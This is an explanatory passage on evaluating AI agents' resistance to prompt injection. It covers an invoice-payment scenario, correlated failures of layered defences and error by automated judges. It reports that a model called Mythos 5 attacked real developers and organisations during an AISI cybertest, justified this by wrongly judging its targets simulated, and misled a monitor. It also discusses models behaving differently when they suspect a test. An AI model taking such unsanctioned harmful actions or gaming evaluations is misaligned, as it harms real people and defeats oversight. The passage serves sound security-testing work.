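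Mythos 5 attacked a real developer during an AISI test. When Anthropic and AISI investigated the attack, models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they were aware of the test.

A model that suspects it is in a simulation can still behave badly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of the original AISI test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI investigators Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in simulated repeats that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications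 for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The investigators recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

The tester therefore learns less from a good score if the model suspected a test. Bad behaviour still counts against the model, since it may also mistake a real system for a test. None of this establishes that Mythos 5.2 is dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, criticises parts of the system card but tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low. These studies concern the model's own conduct and did not measure whether suspicion helps an agent resist instructions planted by someone else.

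### Defences that fail together

Suppose separate tests show that the invoice agent obeys 5% of planted instructions, the detector misses 10% of attacks and the payment limits fail to stop 20%. Multiplying these figures gives the share of attacks that will get through everything (0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.1%) only if the failures are independent.

Now suppose that 2% of attacks are convincing notices that a supplier has changed banks, and that these fool the agent, the detector and the clerk. On the other 98%, the three defences fail independently, at rates that keep their overall failure rates at 5%, 10% and 20%. Testing each defence separately would give the same results as before, but about 2% of attacks would get past all three, twenty times as many as if every failure were independent. At worst, every attack that the agent obeys also gets past the other two defences, and 5% get through.

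The correct multiplication uses conditional probabilities:

P(all fail) = P(agent obeys) × P(detector misses, given that the agent obeyed) × P(limits fail, given both).

A detector's ordinary miss rate covers all attacks, including crude ones that the agent would have refused anyway. The firm needs the miss rate on the attacks that worked. In the BrowseSafe++ tests, a second copy of each model, used as a detector, would have missed about a quarter of the injections that the model followed.

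There is some evidence that a single cause can affect more than one stage. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that models' invalid justifications could make both monitoring and the later analysis of what went wrong harder. In the Mythos 5 incident at Anthropic, the model wrongly reasoned that nothing real was at stake. That reasoning weakened its restraint, misled a monitor in a later test and shaped the company's first explanation. A missing log can similarly hide an attack from both the detector and the investigator.

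This is evidence that shared causes exist, but it doesn't show how often they matter. To measure that, testers would have to follow the same attacks through every stage, which takes many attacks when the early defences are good. If the agent obeys 5% of instructions, 1,000 attacks leave 50 to test the detector. If the detector misses five of those, only five are left to test the payment limits. Testers can save effort by starting the later stages with attacks already known to hijack the agent, as a red team does when it accepts a leg-up. The firm can also choose defences that are unlikely to share a weakness, such as a cap on payments to new accounts, which applies however convincing the invoice is.

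### Comparing versions of one system

A developer might reply that most of these faults matter little in practice. Testers often only want to know whether an update made the agent safer, and a faulty test has the same faults before and after the update.

The formula for judge error partly supports this reply. With the judge described above, the reported rate is 10% + 0.8*α*, so it rises and falls with the true rate. If an update halves the true rate from 10% to 5%, the reported rate falls from 18% to 14%. The developer would correctly conclude that the agent had improved but would underestimate by how much.

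But even under fixed conditions, an update can change how a model writes, and the judge's error rate may change as a result. If the true rate stays at 5% but the new wording leads the judge to count 6% of failed attacks as successes instead of 10%, the reported rate falls from 14% to 10.2% even though security has not improved. Chouldechova and colleagues describe an earlier study in which success rates fell as the models' responses got longer. They think judge error is a plausible reason, because adding text to the end of a harmful answer seldom makes it harmless. They conclude that standardising the set-up is not enough.

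Changes in how much a model suspects it is being tested cause a similar problem. In peralice's experiment, the newer model took the shortcut 23 percentage points less often than the older one with the ordinary prompt, and 46 points less often when the prompt mentioned a benchmark. Both comparisons held the conditions fixed, but the improvement was twice as large with the benchmark prompt, which doesn't resemble ordinary use.

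The reply therefore holds for a narrower purpose than a developer might want. The invoice firm can use a fixed test to check whether an update made its agent worse if it keeps the goals and number of attempts the same, runs enough trials, and has people check a sample of the judge's decisions for each version. It should save every outcome as well as the totals, since Chouldechova and colleagues warn that testers often can't correct these problems afterwards without very detailed records. The firm can't learn from the same test what share of real attacks will succeed, or which of two vendors that use different tests has the safer agent.

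Some findings don't require a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that aims only to discover what can go wrong. If a red team gets one false invoice paid, and the bank's ledger confirms the payment, the firm has a weakness to fix whether the attack works once in ten attempts or once in a thousand.
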